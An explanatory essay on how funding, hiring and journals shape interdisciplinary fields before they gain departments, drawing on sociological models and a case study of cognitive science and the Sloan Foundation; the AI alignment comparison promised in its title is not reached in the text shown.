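# How funding, hiring and publication shape interdisciplinary fields before they have a disciplinary home, and what this suggests for AI alignment

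## What it means for a field to have a disciplinary home

An academic discipline, such as physics, history or economics, is a field of study that universities teach as a degree, staff with permanent posts and organise as a department. Researchers also work on questions that cut across disciplines, and when enough of them do so under a common name, people begin to call their work a new field. Such a field can exist for decades before any university gives it a department, and many never get one.

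Cognitive science is the study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists, anthropologists and AI researchers. Behavioral economics brings psychologists' findings about how people actually judge and choose into economics. Complexity science uses computer models to study systems of many interacting parts, from ant colonies to financial markets. AI alignment, the youngest of the four, is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and is part of AI safety.

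All four began as hybrid fields, which draw their questions, methods and people from several disciplines and have no disciplinary home yet. A disciplinary home is a lasting place in universities, with departments, degrees, permanent posts and recognised journals that belong either to the field itself or to a host discipline. Sociologists call the process of acquiring these things institutionalization. A field is institutionalized when its posts, degrees, journals and regular funding outlast its founders.

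### How a discipline reproduces itself

The sociologist Jerry Jacobs, in *In Defense of Disciplines* (2014), defines a discipline largely by whether many colleges and universities grant degrees in it through a department. Intellectual standing is not enough for a field to qualify. Astronomy is among the oldest sciences, yet in 2009 only 119 US institutions offered a bachelor's degree in it, against 812 for physics, because a college can do without astronomers more easily than without physicists. Translational science, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, had its own journals and societies when Jacobs wrote, and the University of Pennsylvania was putting over eight hundred investigators into a $370 million complex for it. It had no departments or PhD programmes, so by his definition it was not a discipline.

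Departments matter because they renew a discipline's faculty. A department holds faculty lines, which are permanent, budgeted academic posts. Undergraduate enrolment in its courses is a large part of its case when it asks a dean to keep or add a line. Its professors train PhD students. When a line opens, a committee of those professors chooses a new colleague, usually someone with a PhD in the same discipline from a similar department elsewhere. The newcomer has some years to publish in journals that the discipline recognises. Other members of the discipline then judge that record and decide whether the post becomes permanent. If it does, the newcomer goes on training PhD students, who can be hired in the same way.

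The discipline-based department is fairly recent. Brint and colleagues (2012), in *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields*, describe it as a US invention that spread only slowly to Europe and Asia. Stephen Turner, the theorist on whom Jacobs builds, calls this system an "internal labor market" and compares disciplines to cartels because they shut out job-seekers their own members did not train. Louis Menand, a Harvard professor of English, argues that the system's most important function is "the production of the producers", ahead of the production of knowledge.

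In *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) traced the doctorates of 295,089 professors at US universities that grant PhDs. Of those with US doctorates, 80% had trained at 20.4% of universities. A fairly small group of universities therefore trains most of the people who later sit on hiring committees at other universities.

There is a case for all this. Jacobs points out that disciplines are less closed than the word "cartel" implies, because they depend on students choosing their courses, deans approving their budgets, and colleagues in other departments respecting them. Turner notes that people with the same training can judge one another's work. So besides lacking jobs, a hybrid field often has no settled group of people who can tell its good work from its bad.

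### A graduate without a department

Ruth, a hypothetical researcher, has just finished a PhD in cognitive science. Her thesis combined computer models with experiments on children to study how people learn grammar, and she was taught by linguists, psychologists and computer scientists. She now needs a grant, then a job, then tenure, the permanent appointment that US universities award or deny after several years.

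The grant looks the easiest, because the programme she applies to asks for interdisciplinary work. The anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber described a similar panel in a 2003 essay for Institut Nicod's online seminar *Rethinking Interdisciplinarity* (2004). Most of the panel's members were powerful in a single discipline, and very few had done intensive work across several. Most applicants had put ordinary single-discipline projects side by side and added the right vocabulary. Sperber had to choose between a very good proposal that was only superficially interdisciplinary and a decent one that was new and truly hybrid. He voted for the very good one. This is one man's recollection, but his explanation would apply to Ruth. He thought genuinely hybrid proposals were often less well thought through because so little money went into interdisciplinary training.

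Eligibility rules can also exclude interdisciplinary work. *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities* points out that a funder that restricted its interdisciplinary grants to teams from different disciplines would turn away a pair like Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who were both psychologists and whose joint work underlies much of behavioral economics. The same rule would exclude Ruth if she applied alone.

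Suppose Ruth gets the money and looks for a faculty post two years later. In 2015, only 15% of US doctoral graduates obtained a faculty position within three years of the PhD, according to *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering*. The advertisements Ruth can answer come from linguistics, psychology and computer science departments, and each department wants someone to teach its own courses. Jacobs gives the real example of demography, the study of populations, which has respected journals and a scholarly association but no stand-alone departments in the United States and only a handful of doctoral programmes. Its graduates have to find work in sociology, or sometimes in economics, anthropology or public health.

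How much interdisciplinary training hurts job candidates depends on where they apply. In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025) followed 32,977 people into their first tenure-track jobs at US universities. Only 22.0% took a post outside the field of their PhD. People whose doctoral research drew on more disciplines were less likely to start at a top-ranked university, except in mathematics and computing. This disadvantage fell mainly on those who stayed in their original field, while those who changed fields faced little or no disadvantage. Ruth might therefore do better to present herself as a computer scientist with a linguist's perspective than as a generalist.

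Supervisors know about the risk and warn their students about it. Sperber and a psychologist once co-supervised a doctoral student who wanted to write about the cognitive basis and cultural forms of morality. The psychologist pressed him to take a strictly psychological topic instead. Sperber sums up the reasoning as "Interdisciplinary work is for when you already have a job!" They settled on a compromise that played down the mix of disciplines. Ruth has the same problem. She stressed the breadth of her work to the grant panel, but has to make the same work look narrow in most of her job letters.

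Suppose a researcher in a psychology department comes up for tenure, and her best paper is in a linguistics journal that half the tenure committee has never read. The committee sends her publications to outside experts. In *Interdisciplinary and collaborative work*, Klein and Falk-Krzesinski (2017) report that committees typically judge interdisciplinary candidates by the standards of a single discipline, and that committee members and outside reviewers are often unevenly familiar with the candidate's work. In a survey for a 2004 National Research Council report, provosts (universities' chief academic officers) ranked promotion first among five major impediments to interdisciplinary research on their campuses.

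The choice of journal can matter a great deal. In economics, where the five most prestigious journals dominate, Heckman and Moktan's *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* examined economists hired by the top 35 US departments between 1996 and 2010. Publishing three articles in those five journals was associated with a 370% higher rate of receiving tenure, compared with candidates who had similar numbers of publications but none in the five. That is a correlation within one unusually hierarchical discipline, and it may be extreme. Still, journal lists can work against hybrid research in other fields. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (2011) compared British research units in innovation studies, a hybrid field, with leading business schools. The top journals in the business schools' official ranking covered a narrower range of disciplines than those lower down,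 so an assessment based on the ranking favoured the business schools.

Ruth can protect herself by writing up each result twice, once for psychologists and once for linguists, as Sperber did for psychologists and anthropologists. This takes time that her colleagues spend on new work. Even if she gets tenure, she will be a professor of psychology, her students will take psychology PhDs, and cognitive science will still have no faculty line.

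### Four things that can happen to a hybrid field

Over thirty or forty years, many careers like Ruth's determine what becomes of a field. It may become a new discipline, with its own departments that hire one another's graduates. Computer science became one, and 601 US institutions offered a bachelor's degree in it by 2009.

Absorption means that the hybrid field becomes a specialty inside one existing discipline, as behavioral economics did within economics. Its researchers get posts, students and journals, but on that discipline's terms, and the discipline's professors decide whose work is good.

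A scientific platform is a looser arrangement, in which specialists meet and share tools and a label but keep their own disciplines. The sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni coined the term in *Complexity sciences* (2021). A physicist and a geographer may attend the same complexity workshop, use the same modelling software and apply for funding together, then return to their own departments. Li Vigni's main case is complexity science, and he guesses that cognitive science is another, though he has not done fieldwork on it. Sperber's account supports this guess. It describes the disciplines within cognitive science as still separate in 2003, though each had borrowed concepts and methods from the others.

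The last possibility is that the field disappears. Its meetings stop, its journals close or change their subject, and no one trains successors. Disappearance can be hard to tell from absorption, since some discipline may still use one of the field's methods long after everyone has dropped the field's name.

A field that "survived" may have become a new discipline, been absorbed into an existing one, or become a platform. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, the private research centre that launched complexity science, wanted a new discipline and failed to create one. Yet more than sixty complexity institutes now exist around the world, which looks like survival by any ordinary standard. Whether absorption counts as success also depends on what a founder wanted. It would satisfy someone who wanted economists to take psychology seriously, but not someone who wanted an independent science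 of human choice. A practical way to tell the outcomes apart is to ask where a field's new PhDs find permanent jobs and who decides whether they keep them.

### Channels of influence and kinds of evidence

Outsiders and established academics can affect the outcome through funding, hiring and publication. Foundations and government agencies decide which projects get money. They sometimes also fund field-building, meaning training, meetings, fellowships and journals that create a research community as well as individual results. Department committees and deans decide who gets a faculty position. Editors and referees decide which papers appear in respected journals. These decisions affect one another, because hiring committees consider where candidates have published and grant panels consider what posts applicants hold.

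Money can affect what kind of field emerges as well as whether it lasts. In *The Santa Fe Institute's economic and geographical influence on the computational bent*, Li Vigni partly attributes complexity science's reliance on computers to the institute's tight budget for facilities.

Researchers have studied these channels in several ways. Sociological models describe the steps by which a group of scholars may become a field. Historians can look for these steps, but the models cannot establish that they took place in a particular case. Archival histories use letters, minutes and grant files to show who decided what in one field, and why, but not what would have happened if the decisions had been different. Statistical studies of grants, careers and journal submissions can measure how common and how large a pattern is across thousands of people, but seldom reveal the reasons for it.

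*The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) reports on two of Leahey's own studies. In the first, which covered 854 scientists at US research centres, the more interdisciplinary scientists published fewer papers but received more citations. In the second, interviews with 18 humanities scholars suggested why output is lower, since most of them described the extra time and mental effort that a second discipline demands. But every scientist in the sample had published something and every scholar interviewed already had tenure, so the studies left out people for whom the effort had been too much.

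This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from the cases that lasted long enough for someone to study them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge it in their data, which leave out everyone who never got a faculty post. If Ruth had given up after two years of applications, the data would have left her out, and the measured penalty for mixed training would have been smaller than the one she faced. The problem is worse with whole fields. Suppose a foundation backs ten hybrid fields in the same way and nine disappear. The tenth has an institute, an archive and retired founders willing to be interviewed, so a historian writes about that one, and readers conclude that the foundation's method works.

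Funders look for promising fields, so money tends to go to fields that are already doing well, and it can later be mistaken for the cause of their success. In complexity science, the dates help show which came first. Li Vigni counts about twenty complexity institutes in 2001 and about forty in 2005. The European Commission's main period of support for the field, worth more than €100 million, ran from 2004 to 2015. Much of the doubling probably came too early for the Commission's money to explain it, and Li Vigni thinks the success of network theory is the likelier cause. The number reached sixty by 2010, and the money may have helped with that later growth.

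The same question arises for individual researchers. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared Russian medical researchers who won a grant with applicants who did not. The winners did not go on to publish more articles or collect more citations than the rejected applicants, even after adjusting for how much each group had published beforehand. This was one national competition, and results elsewhere vary widely. In one physics programme, the winners published an average of six more articles than the rejected applicants. Studies of this kind can at least compare winners with rejected applicants. A historian of a whole field usually has no near-identical field that applied for the same money and was refused, and has to work from the order of events and what the funders wrote when they made their choice.

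## Sociological models of how new fields form

The sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins compared experimental psychology, the laboratory study of the mind, across several countries. Historians can sometimes use this method when they cannot find two near-identical fields to compare. Ben-David and Collins's model is the oldest of five that try to explain how a new field forms, and it gives the most weight to jobs.

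### Blocked careers and open chairs

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, argued that ideas grow into a science when people can make a new kind of career out of them. They used this to explain why a continuous tradition of research in psychology began only in Germany. Philosophers and physiologists had written about the mind for centuries, and by the nineteenth century the ideas needed for a science of psychology were available in several countries.

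To find where the tradition of experimental psychology began, Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins (1966) took names from five histories of psychology and traced who had taught whom. They defined a founder as someone who had not studied under a psychologist but had trained psychologists himself. Germany had five: Wilhelm Wundt, Franz Brentano, G. E. Müller, Carl Stumpf and Hermann Ebbinghaus. Most of the early British and American psychologists had learned from these men or their students. France also had original researchers, but the three most independent left only four notable followers between them. Gustav Fechner, a German who applied experimental methods to sensation in the 1850s, does not count as a founder because he left no school.

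Ben-David and Collins attribute the German lead to the market for professorships. German universities created fifteen chairs (full professorships) of physiology between 1850 and 1864. Men of about the same age filled them and stayed for decades, so younger physiologists had few openings. Philosophy had about twice as many chairs, but physiologists thought it unscientific. Wundt, a physiologist, had spent 17 years as a lecturer and failed to get the physiology chair at Heidelberg in 1871. He took a philosophy chair in Zurich in 1874 and a better one in Leipzig the next year. To keep his standing as a scientist, he continued to use physiology's experimental methods and insisted that he was not doing ordinary philosophy.

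Ben-David and Collins describe role hybridization, in which someone moves to a less respected profession and creates a new job by applying the methods of their old profession to the subject of the new one. They think this requires three conditions, which only Germany met.

| Country | Did researchers depend on university posts? | Were openings better in philosophy than in physiology? | Did philosophy rank below physiology? |
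|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes, in the end | Slightly | No |
| Britain | Much less | Slightly | No |
| United States before 1880 | Hardly any research posts existed | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In France, prestige belonged to individuals more than to disciplines. Alfred Binet could work on law, insects, psychiatry and educational tests without justifying himself to any one discipline. The Collège de France created a chair of experimental psychology for Théodule Ribot, but posts there were for research, so he had no students to train. In Britain a thinker could become famous without a university post, as Herbert Spencer and John Stuart Mill did. American colleges did little research until graduate schools appeared in the 1870s. Students of the Germans then spread psychology quickly there.

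The comparison is ingenious, but its three conditions are drawn from its only positive case. The German founders also fit the model only loosely. Four of the five were philosophers who borrowed from physiology, and only Wundt was a physiologist who moved into philosophy. Kusch (1995), in *Psychologism*, reports objections from the historians Dorothy Ross and Mitchell Ash, who found that competition in philosophy was stiffer than Ben-David and Collins had assumed. On their reading, experimental skill was partly a way to stand out in a crowded discipline.

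Ben-David and Collins's own count of posts gives the objection some support. In 1873 physiology had 4 people in junior posts for 19 chairs, while philosophy had 37 for 40. Physiology had more juniors per chair than philosophy only later, with 29 for 20 chairs in 1900. Their better evidence covers whole faculties. Among those who qualified as lecturers in the 1870s, 24% in medicine never rose higher, compared with 14% in the philosophical faculties, which taught many subjects besides philosophy.

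Kusch accepts the corrections but keeps the idea of a hybrid role, since both friends and enemies of the new psychology described its practitioners that way. He also shows that experimental psychologists held 3 of 39 full professorships in philosophy in 1892 and 10 of 44 in 1913. Seven of those ten were Wundt's students or his students' students. The psychologists had built a field inside another discipline's departments, and other philosophers were trying to push them out.

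The model implies that a funder's research grants do little unless there are posts for the researchers to move into. It also implies that creating more jobs in the parent discipline could slow a hybrid field down, because fewer people would have a reason to leave.

### From loose network to specialty

Nicholas Mullins was more interested in what happens after a field's founders have started. In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), he studied the phage group, biologists and physicists who used viruses that infect bacteria to investigate heredity. Its leading figure was Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had come to the United States on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. Molecular biology grew partly out of the group's work.

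Mullins divides the growth of phage research into four stages. In the first, the paradigm group, scattered people work on similar problems but may hardly know one another. In the second, the communication network, they exchange results and visit one another regularly. The phage workers agreed to concentrate on a few standard viruses, which let them compare experiments. In the third, the cluster, researchers and students work closely together, often in one or two places, and see themselves as a group. The phage course that Delbrück started at Cold Spring Harbor in 1945 gave newcomers a common training. In the fourth, the specialty, the field has posts, journals and regular ways of training and recruiting people, and no longer depends on its founders.

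The last step requires the cluster to break up. In Mullins's later version of the model, as summarised in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, students become successful in their own right until one institution can no longer hold them all, and they take the approach elsewhere. Most groups never reach this step, and whether a group does depends on whether it has a research programme.

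A field therefore needs different kinds of help as it grows. A network benefits from travel money and meetings, a cluster needs posts and students in one place, and a specialty needs jobs at many universities. A funder who pays generously for a single centre may produce an excellent cluster with no jobs elsewhere for its graduates. The stages come from a group that succeeded, so they are more useful for understanding how a group can succeed than why most fail.

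### New fields as movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements*, did include failures. Scott Frickel and Neil Gross treat a new field as something like a political movement, in which people organise to pursue a research programme that other scholars resist. They built the theory from a varied set of cases, successful and unsuccessful, and reduced it to four propositions:

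- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main intellectual tendencies of their day.
- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, especially jobs for its members, prestige and organisational support.
- It is more likely to succeed when it has many places to recruit, such as laboratories, conferences and graduate programmes.
- Its success depends on framing, meaning how well members present their ideas so that they speak to the concerns of the scholars they want to win over.

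Frickel and Gross's first proposition doesn't fit Wundt well, since he was a frustrated lecturer when he changed fields. They reason that established scholars are better able to take the risk and have the influence to bring others along. Both accounts could be right if eminent people start the argument and most of those who change fields are juniors with poor prospects.

The propositions on jobs and recruitment translate easily into advice for funders. According to Li Vigni, complexity science gained dozens of institutes without becoming a discipline, which suggests that places to meet are not enough by themselves. The proposition on framing is harder to test, because a historian who knows that a movement succeeded will usually find that it had framed its ideas well. None of the four propositions includes an estimate of how large an effect to expect.

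### Ideas as epidemics

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, did put numbers on growth. They adapted the equations that epidemiologists use for infectious disease, with a new idea in place of the virus:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \Lambda N - \frac{\beta S I}{N}$$

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \kappa E - \frac{\rho E I}{N}$$

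$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \kappa E + \frac{\rho E I}{N} - \gamma I$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The left-hand side of each line is the yearly change in the size of one group.

- *S* (susceptible) is the number of researchers who might take up the idea.
- *E* (exposed) is the number who are learning it but have not yet published on it.
- *I* (infected) is the number who publish on it and can pass it on.
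- *R* (recovered) is the number who have stopped publishing on it.
- *N* is the total, *S* + *E* + *I* + *R*.
- Λ is the rate at which new potential recruits arrive, as a share of *N*.
- β is the number of people a year whom one publishing author would win over if everyone else were susceptible.
- κ is the rate at which learners start to publish, so 1/κ is the average apprenticeship in years.
- ρ measures how much further contact with publishing authors speeds learners up.
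- γ is the rate at which authors leave the topic, so 1/γ is the average time they stay.

Suppose a field has 900 susceptible researchers, 50 learners and 50 publishing authors, and nobody has left yet. Let β = 1.5, κ = 0.5 (a two-year apprenticeship), γ = 0.25 (four years of publishing), Λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0. At these rates, about 1.5 × 900 × 50 / 1,000 = 67.5 people begin to learn the idea over the next year. About 25 learners publish for the first time, 12.5 authors leave, and 50 new potential recruits arrive. The field ends the year with about 92 learners and 62 publishing authors.

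The ratio β/γ, written R₀, is the number of people one author wins over before leaving, if nearly everyone is still susceptible. Here it is 6. If R₀ is below 1 and ρ is zero, authors leave faster than they recruit replacements and the field shrinks. Posts that kept authors on the topic for eight years instead of four would double R₀ to 12. Shorter training would make the field grow faster but would not change R₀, which does not depend on κ. A talk by the same group, *The power of a good idea*, addresses whether agencies should fund students, meetings or individual investigators. In the equations, funding students mostly raises Λ and funding meetings mostly raises β.

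The researchers fitted the model to six fields, including carbon nanotubes, quantum computing and cosmological inflation (a theory of the early universe). Estimated apprenticeships ranged from 1.4 to 5 years, and R₀ from about 2 to 64. The fields that crossed disciplines began with about 9,000 to 30,000 potential recruits, while the two narrow physics topics had fewer than 1,000. This larger pool is an advantage that the hiring evidence tends not to show.

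The curves match the data closely, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the model has nine adjustable numbers (four starting populations and five rates) and each field supplies only one fairly smooth curve of author numbers. Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether a field grew by attracting new people or by converting researchers already working nearby, which a funder would support through different programmes.

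### When collaborators join up

The same group then looked at who writes papers with whom. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, mapped eight fields as networks in which two authors are linked if they have ever published together on the topic. The links followed a simple rule:

$$L = A\,n^{\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the number of links, *n* is the number of authors, *A* is a constant for each field, and α is the densification exponent. If α is 1, links grow in proportion to authors. If α is above 1, the average author has more collaborators as the field grows.

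A later paper, *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015), reports *A* = 0.28 and α = 1.21 for cosmic strings, a topic in theoretical physics. With 100 authors, the rule gives about 74 links. Each link joins two people, so the average author has about 1.5 collaborators. With 1,000 authors, it gives about 1,194 links and 2.4 collaborators per author. If α were 1, the larger field would have about 736 links and still 1.5 collaborators per author.

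Once the average is high enough, most of the separate groups join into one connected network. Research on cosmic strings reached that point at about 228 authors, and sustainability science, which draws on many disciplines, at about 6,285. Quantum computing also mixes disciplines but needed only 171 authors, so breadth does not always cause such a delay.

Of the eight fields, only cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, never formed a connected collaboration network. It had 1,637 authors and a densification exponent of 0.99. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, the project report behind the published paper, conclude that researchers collaborate widely only once they share concepts and techniques. Quantum computing supports this conclusion, since its network did not densify until new algorithms appeared in the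 mid-1990s.

But Bettencourt and Kaiser also offer an explanation based on jobs. Postdocs, researchers on short contracts after the PhD, move every few years and link the laboratories they pass through. Postdoctoral positions last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, so people circulate more slowly, and the biomedical fields densified less. If this is right, a fellowship scheme that moved young researchers around could build a connected field. Bettencourt and Kaiser call the hypothesis preliminary. They also think a connected network is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, though they have only one failed field to test that on.

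### What the models disagree about

The models differ on whether careers or ideas come first. Ben-David and Collins put careers first, because the ideas behind psychology had been around for a long time before anyone built a science on them. John Greenwood gives more weight to ideas. In his account, Wundt adopted physiology's experimental methods because they had worked so well there and he thought a scientific psychology should use them.

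Quantum computing shows how hard it can be to tell whether discovery or recruitment comes first in a new field. In 1982 Richard Feynman showed how quantum systems could compute, and David Deutsch developed the theory in 1985. The epidemic model fits best if recruitment begins in 1990, after this early work but a few years before the algorithms that showed the machines' advantages.

Records of individual careers offer a better test of whether job prospects or ideas matter more in drawing people into a new field. If job prospects matter more, newcomers should come mainly from crowded disciplines and gather where posts are open, even if the ideas are just as well known elsewhere. If ideas matter more, people should move into the field after a striking result, whatever their prospects in their original discipline.

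The other disagreement is about whether outside money can start a field or only speed it up. Frickel and Gross argue that movements emerge from discontent among senior scholars and that resources affect whether they succeed, so a funder will normally find a movement already under way. In the case Ben-David and Collins studied, the decisive resource was a set of philosophy chairs that had not been created for psychology.

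The epidemic equations are consistent with both views. If a field has no authors and no learners, nobody will take up the idea, however much a funder raises Λ. But if a few authors exist and R₀ is just below 1, money that keeps them on the topic longer could decide whether the field survives. The useful evidence is therefore what existed before the first large grant and what remained after the last. A field that already had students, meetings and a steady flow of papers, and kept growing when the money stopped, probably needed the funder only to grow faster.

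## Cognitive science and the Sloan Foundation

Cognitive science already had a name, a journal and researchers at several universities when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder of science, began to support it in the late 1970s. We can therefore compare what the field had before its best-known funder arrived with what it kept afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because other funders had been supporting parts of the field since 1958.

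### Before Sloan

In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003), a Harvard psychologist who took part in most of this early history, dates the field's conception to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at MIT. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a computer program that proved theorems in logic, the linguist Noam Chomsky presented a mathematical theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that the three subjects belonged together. Most experimental psychologists in the United States were then behaviourists, who thought psychology should study only the observable behaviour of people and animals.

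In the summer of 1958, twenty social scientists spent three weeks learning to simulate thinking on a computer at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation with close ties to the US military. Newell and Simon ran the institute with five other staff, including Miller. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) sponsored it, with backing from the Ford Foundation and RAND, among others. In the SSRC's *Simulating Cognition*, the historian Hunter Heyck compared what the participants and staff published before and after the institute, and found that nearly half had noticeably changed their topics or methods. Robert Abelson, for example, had worked on statistical measurement, but by 1961 had launched a project that led to computer simulations of presidential elections. Heyck points out that some of them would probably have taken up computers anyway, since they were interested enough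 to apply.

He also credits the institute with part of the spread of mathematical modelling in the leading social science journals, from about 1% of articles before 1950 to roughly 25% in 1960. Twenty people are unlikely to have caused much of that increase in two years. Psychology, the discipline the organisers most wanted to change, was the slowest to take up modelling. By about 1970 only 31% of articles in *Psychological Review* used it, against more than 60% in the leading journals of economics, political science, sociology and anthropology. The institute may have had more influence on funding. Miller, Simon and two others who were there later helped persuade the US National Institute of Mental Health to pay for computers for psychological research.

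The next patron was the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another private foundation. In 1960 Miller and his colleague Jerome Bruner used a Carnegie grant to open Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, in rooms that a dean found for them. In the mid-1940s, two Harvard sociology professors had blocked an appointment Bruner sought in their department because they thought his interests and methods were too far outside their field.

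The centre's guests included linguists, mathematicians, a historian and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. *Instituting the science of mind* (Cohen-Cole, 2007) uses Harvard's and Carnegie's archives to trace how they worked together. At first they traded methods and ideas, as hoped by the directors and patrons, who believed that creative science came from searching widely for new tools. Within several years, once the research was well under way, people from different disciplines were mostly working in parallel. Generous funding and shared rooms were evidently not enough to keep the exchange going, even though the founders wanted it. The centre lasted until 1972. Miller calls it a success because its young graduates "grew up to become important psychologists", which also suggests that they found jobs in psychology.

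The name "cognitive science" was in use by 1975 (Abrahamsen and Bechtel, *History and core themes*), and the journal *Cognitive Science* followed in 1977. Gentner's *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (2019) lists the journal's four founders as two AI researchers, Roger Schank and Eugene Charniak, and two psychologists who leaned towards AI, Allan Collins and Donald Norman. Collins told her they had thought that AI, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related problems and that a journal on the links between them would be useful. Schank, Collins and Norman incorporated the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. None of this needed Sloan's grants, although it drew on people whose careers Ford, Carnegie and the military had helped. In Mullins's terms, the field had a communication network and had already had one cluster, at Harvard.

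### What Sloan paid for

Sloan had just finished a neuroscience programme that it considered highly successful, and two of its vice-presidents wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind. They chose the name "cognitive science" from several already in use, including "cognitive studies" at Harvard and "information-processing psychology" at Carnegie Mellon.

Miller heard of Sloan's interest in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington, a member of the foundation's staff. Klivington had been talking to AI researchers at MIT and was considering a recommendation to invest in AI. Miller told him that such an investment would be spent on computers, and that AI was only part of a much larger movement. He named six disciplines: psychology, linguistics and computer science at the centre, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy at the edge. He thinks the argument was well received because critics had accused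 Sloan of becoming "part of the MIT endowment". Miller was recalling, 26 years later, an argument that he had won. If he is right, Sloan's worry about its reputation helped to decide which disciplines belonged to the field.

A committee drawn from the six disciplines met once, in Kansas City, to describe the state of the field in 1978 and recommend what Sloan should do. Its members soon found that each knew one discipline and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours they stopped judging one another's subjects, and each member summarised his or her own. Three editors, Miller, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker, patched the summaries together. The result resembled the side-by-side grant proposals that Sperber complained about.

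The report defined the field by a shared aim, to discover "the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain carries them out. Its only figure placed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon and drew a line between any two that already had a well-defined area of joint research, as linguistics and psychology had in psycholinguistics. The committee drew eleven of the fifteen possible lines. The report remained unpublished, but textbooks and articles have reproduced the hexagon ever since.

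Sloan had a second committee of experts review the report and then accepted it. The foundation gave grants to several universities on condition that they spend the money on communication between disciplines. Miller says that, as a result, seminars, colloquia and symposia flourished for several years, and many scholars came to know and tolerate work in other disciplines. He doesn't give the programme's total cost or end date, and the only recipient he names is Michael Gazzaniga, then at Cornell Medical School, who received one of the smaller grants. We therefore can't tell from his account whether the universities that received the most money did the most with it.

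These were real gains, but the scholars at the seminars already had posts in psychology, linguistics or computer science. The grants for communication between disciplines did not require deans to create faculty positions, and hiring committees remained in the existing departments.

### After Sloan

Miller regrets that Sloan did not follow up the programme. Part of the foundation's interest moved to economics, where its officer Eric Wanner later started another programme involving psychologists. By 2003 some veterans doubted that the cognitive science programme had worked, or that cognitive science was a single field. Miller had come to prefer the plural, "the cognitive sciences".

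Meanwhile, more universities had begun teaching cognitive science. The 1993 workshop report *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* counted more than 40 undergraduate programmes at leading US universities and colleges. Most were interdepartmental, and setting one up involved difficult negotiations between departments. By 2018, 33 institutions in North America offered a bachelor's degree in cognitive science, far fewer than offer one even in astronomy. This is not necessarily a decline from 1993, since the earlier count may include programmes without a full degree.

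Only four cognitive science departments in the world granted PhDs in 2018, including those at Johns Hopkins, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Central European University. The University of California, San Diego also has a department, which Norman helped to start. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Cognitive Science in Higher Education*, Lombrozo (2025) told a Cognitive Science Society discussion that few universities have such departments, and that even these often rely on other departments' courses to fill the curriculum. Lombrozo directs Princeton's cognitive science programme, but her post is in the university's psychology department.

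Around 1990 the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts put up $12 million for the first three years of a programme in a neighbouring field, cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain carries out mental processes. Pennisi reported in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that the foundations would give six institutions $1.2 million each over three years, a total of $7.2 million, or 60% of the budget. More than a dozen universities competed for the grants, including Harvard, MIT, Yale, Oxford and a San Diego consortium.

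The rest of the programme funded individuals. *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* (Dupont) describes research grants of $30,000 a year for two years, with a preference for work that joined at least two subfields. The programme also offered one-year grants to scientists who wanted postdoctoral training in a different field. One centre grant cost as much as twenty research grants, so most of the money still went to a few places. But unlike Sloan's condition, the training grants paid young researchers to change field, at the career stage when people are most likely to do so.

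Miller credits Gazzaniga's small Sloan grant with starting what became cognitive neuroscience. The vice-presidents had first wanted to connect brain and mind, but Miller persuaded the foundation to treat neuroscience as peripheral. By his account, one of the Sloan programme's smaller awards came closest to their original idea, and that part of the programme attracted the next $12 million. Pennisi and Dupont both announced the new programme as it started, so their announcements don't show how many people it drew away from cognitive science. But it gave any university with researchers on the mind a good reason to write its next proposal about the brain.

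### Did psychology absorb the field?

In 2019 Rafael Núñez, a cognitive scientist at San Diego, and five co-authors argued in "What happened to cognitive science?" that the field had begun as a multidisciplinary one, in which several disciplines study the same subject, and had failed to become an interdisciplinary one with common theories, methods and training. One of the co-authors, Carson Miller Rigoli, set out the evidence again the following year with four other researchers. Their paper, *Where is Cognitive Science Now?* (Rigoli, Goel and colleagues, 2020), describes four indicators. The table gives the samples and findings, with some details that critics of the study have reported.

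| Indicator | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Author affiliations | All 1,020 articles in *Cognitive Science* from 2000 | Most contributors worked in psychology |
| Citations | Journals citing, and cited by, *Cognitive Science*, compared for 2000, 2007 and 2014 | Cognitive psychology increasingly dominated |
| Faculty doctorates | Faculty of the four departments that granted PhDs | Too many psychologists relative to other disciplines, and no anthropologists |
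| Curricula | All 33 North American institutions with a bachelor's degree in 2018 | Heavy dependence on psychology, no course common to all, and none clearly requiring anthropology |

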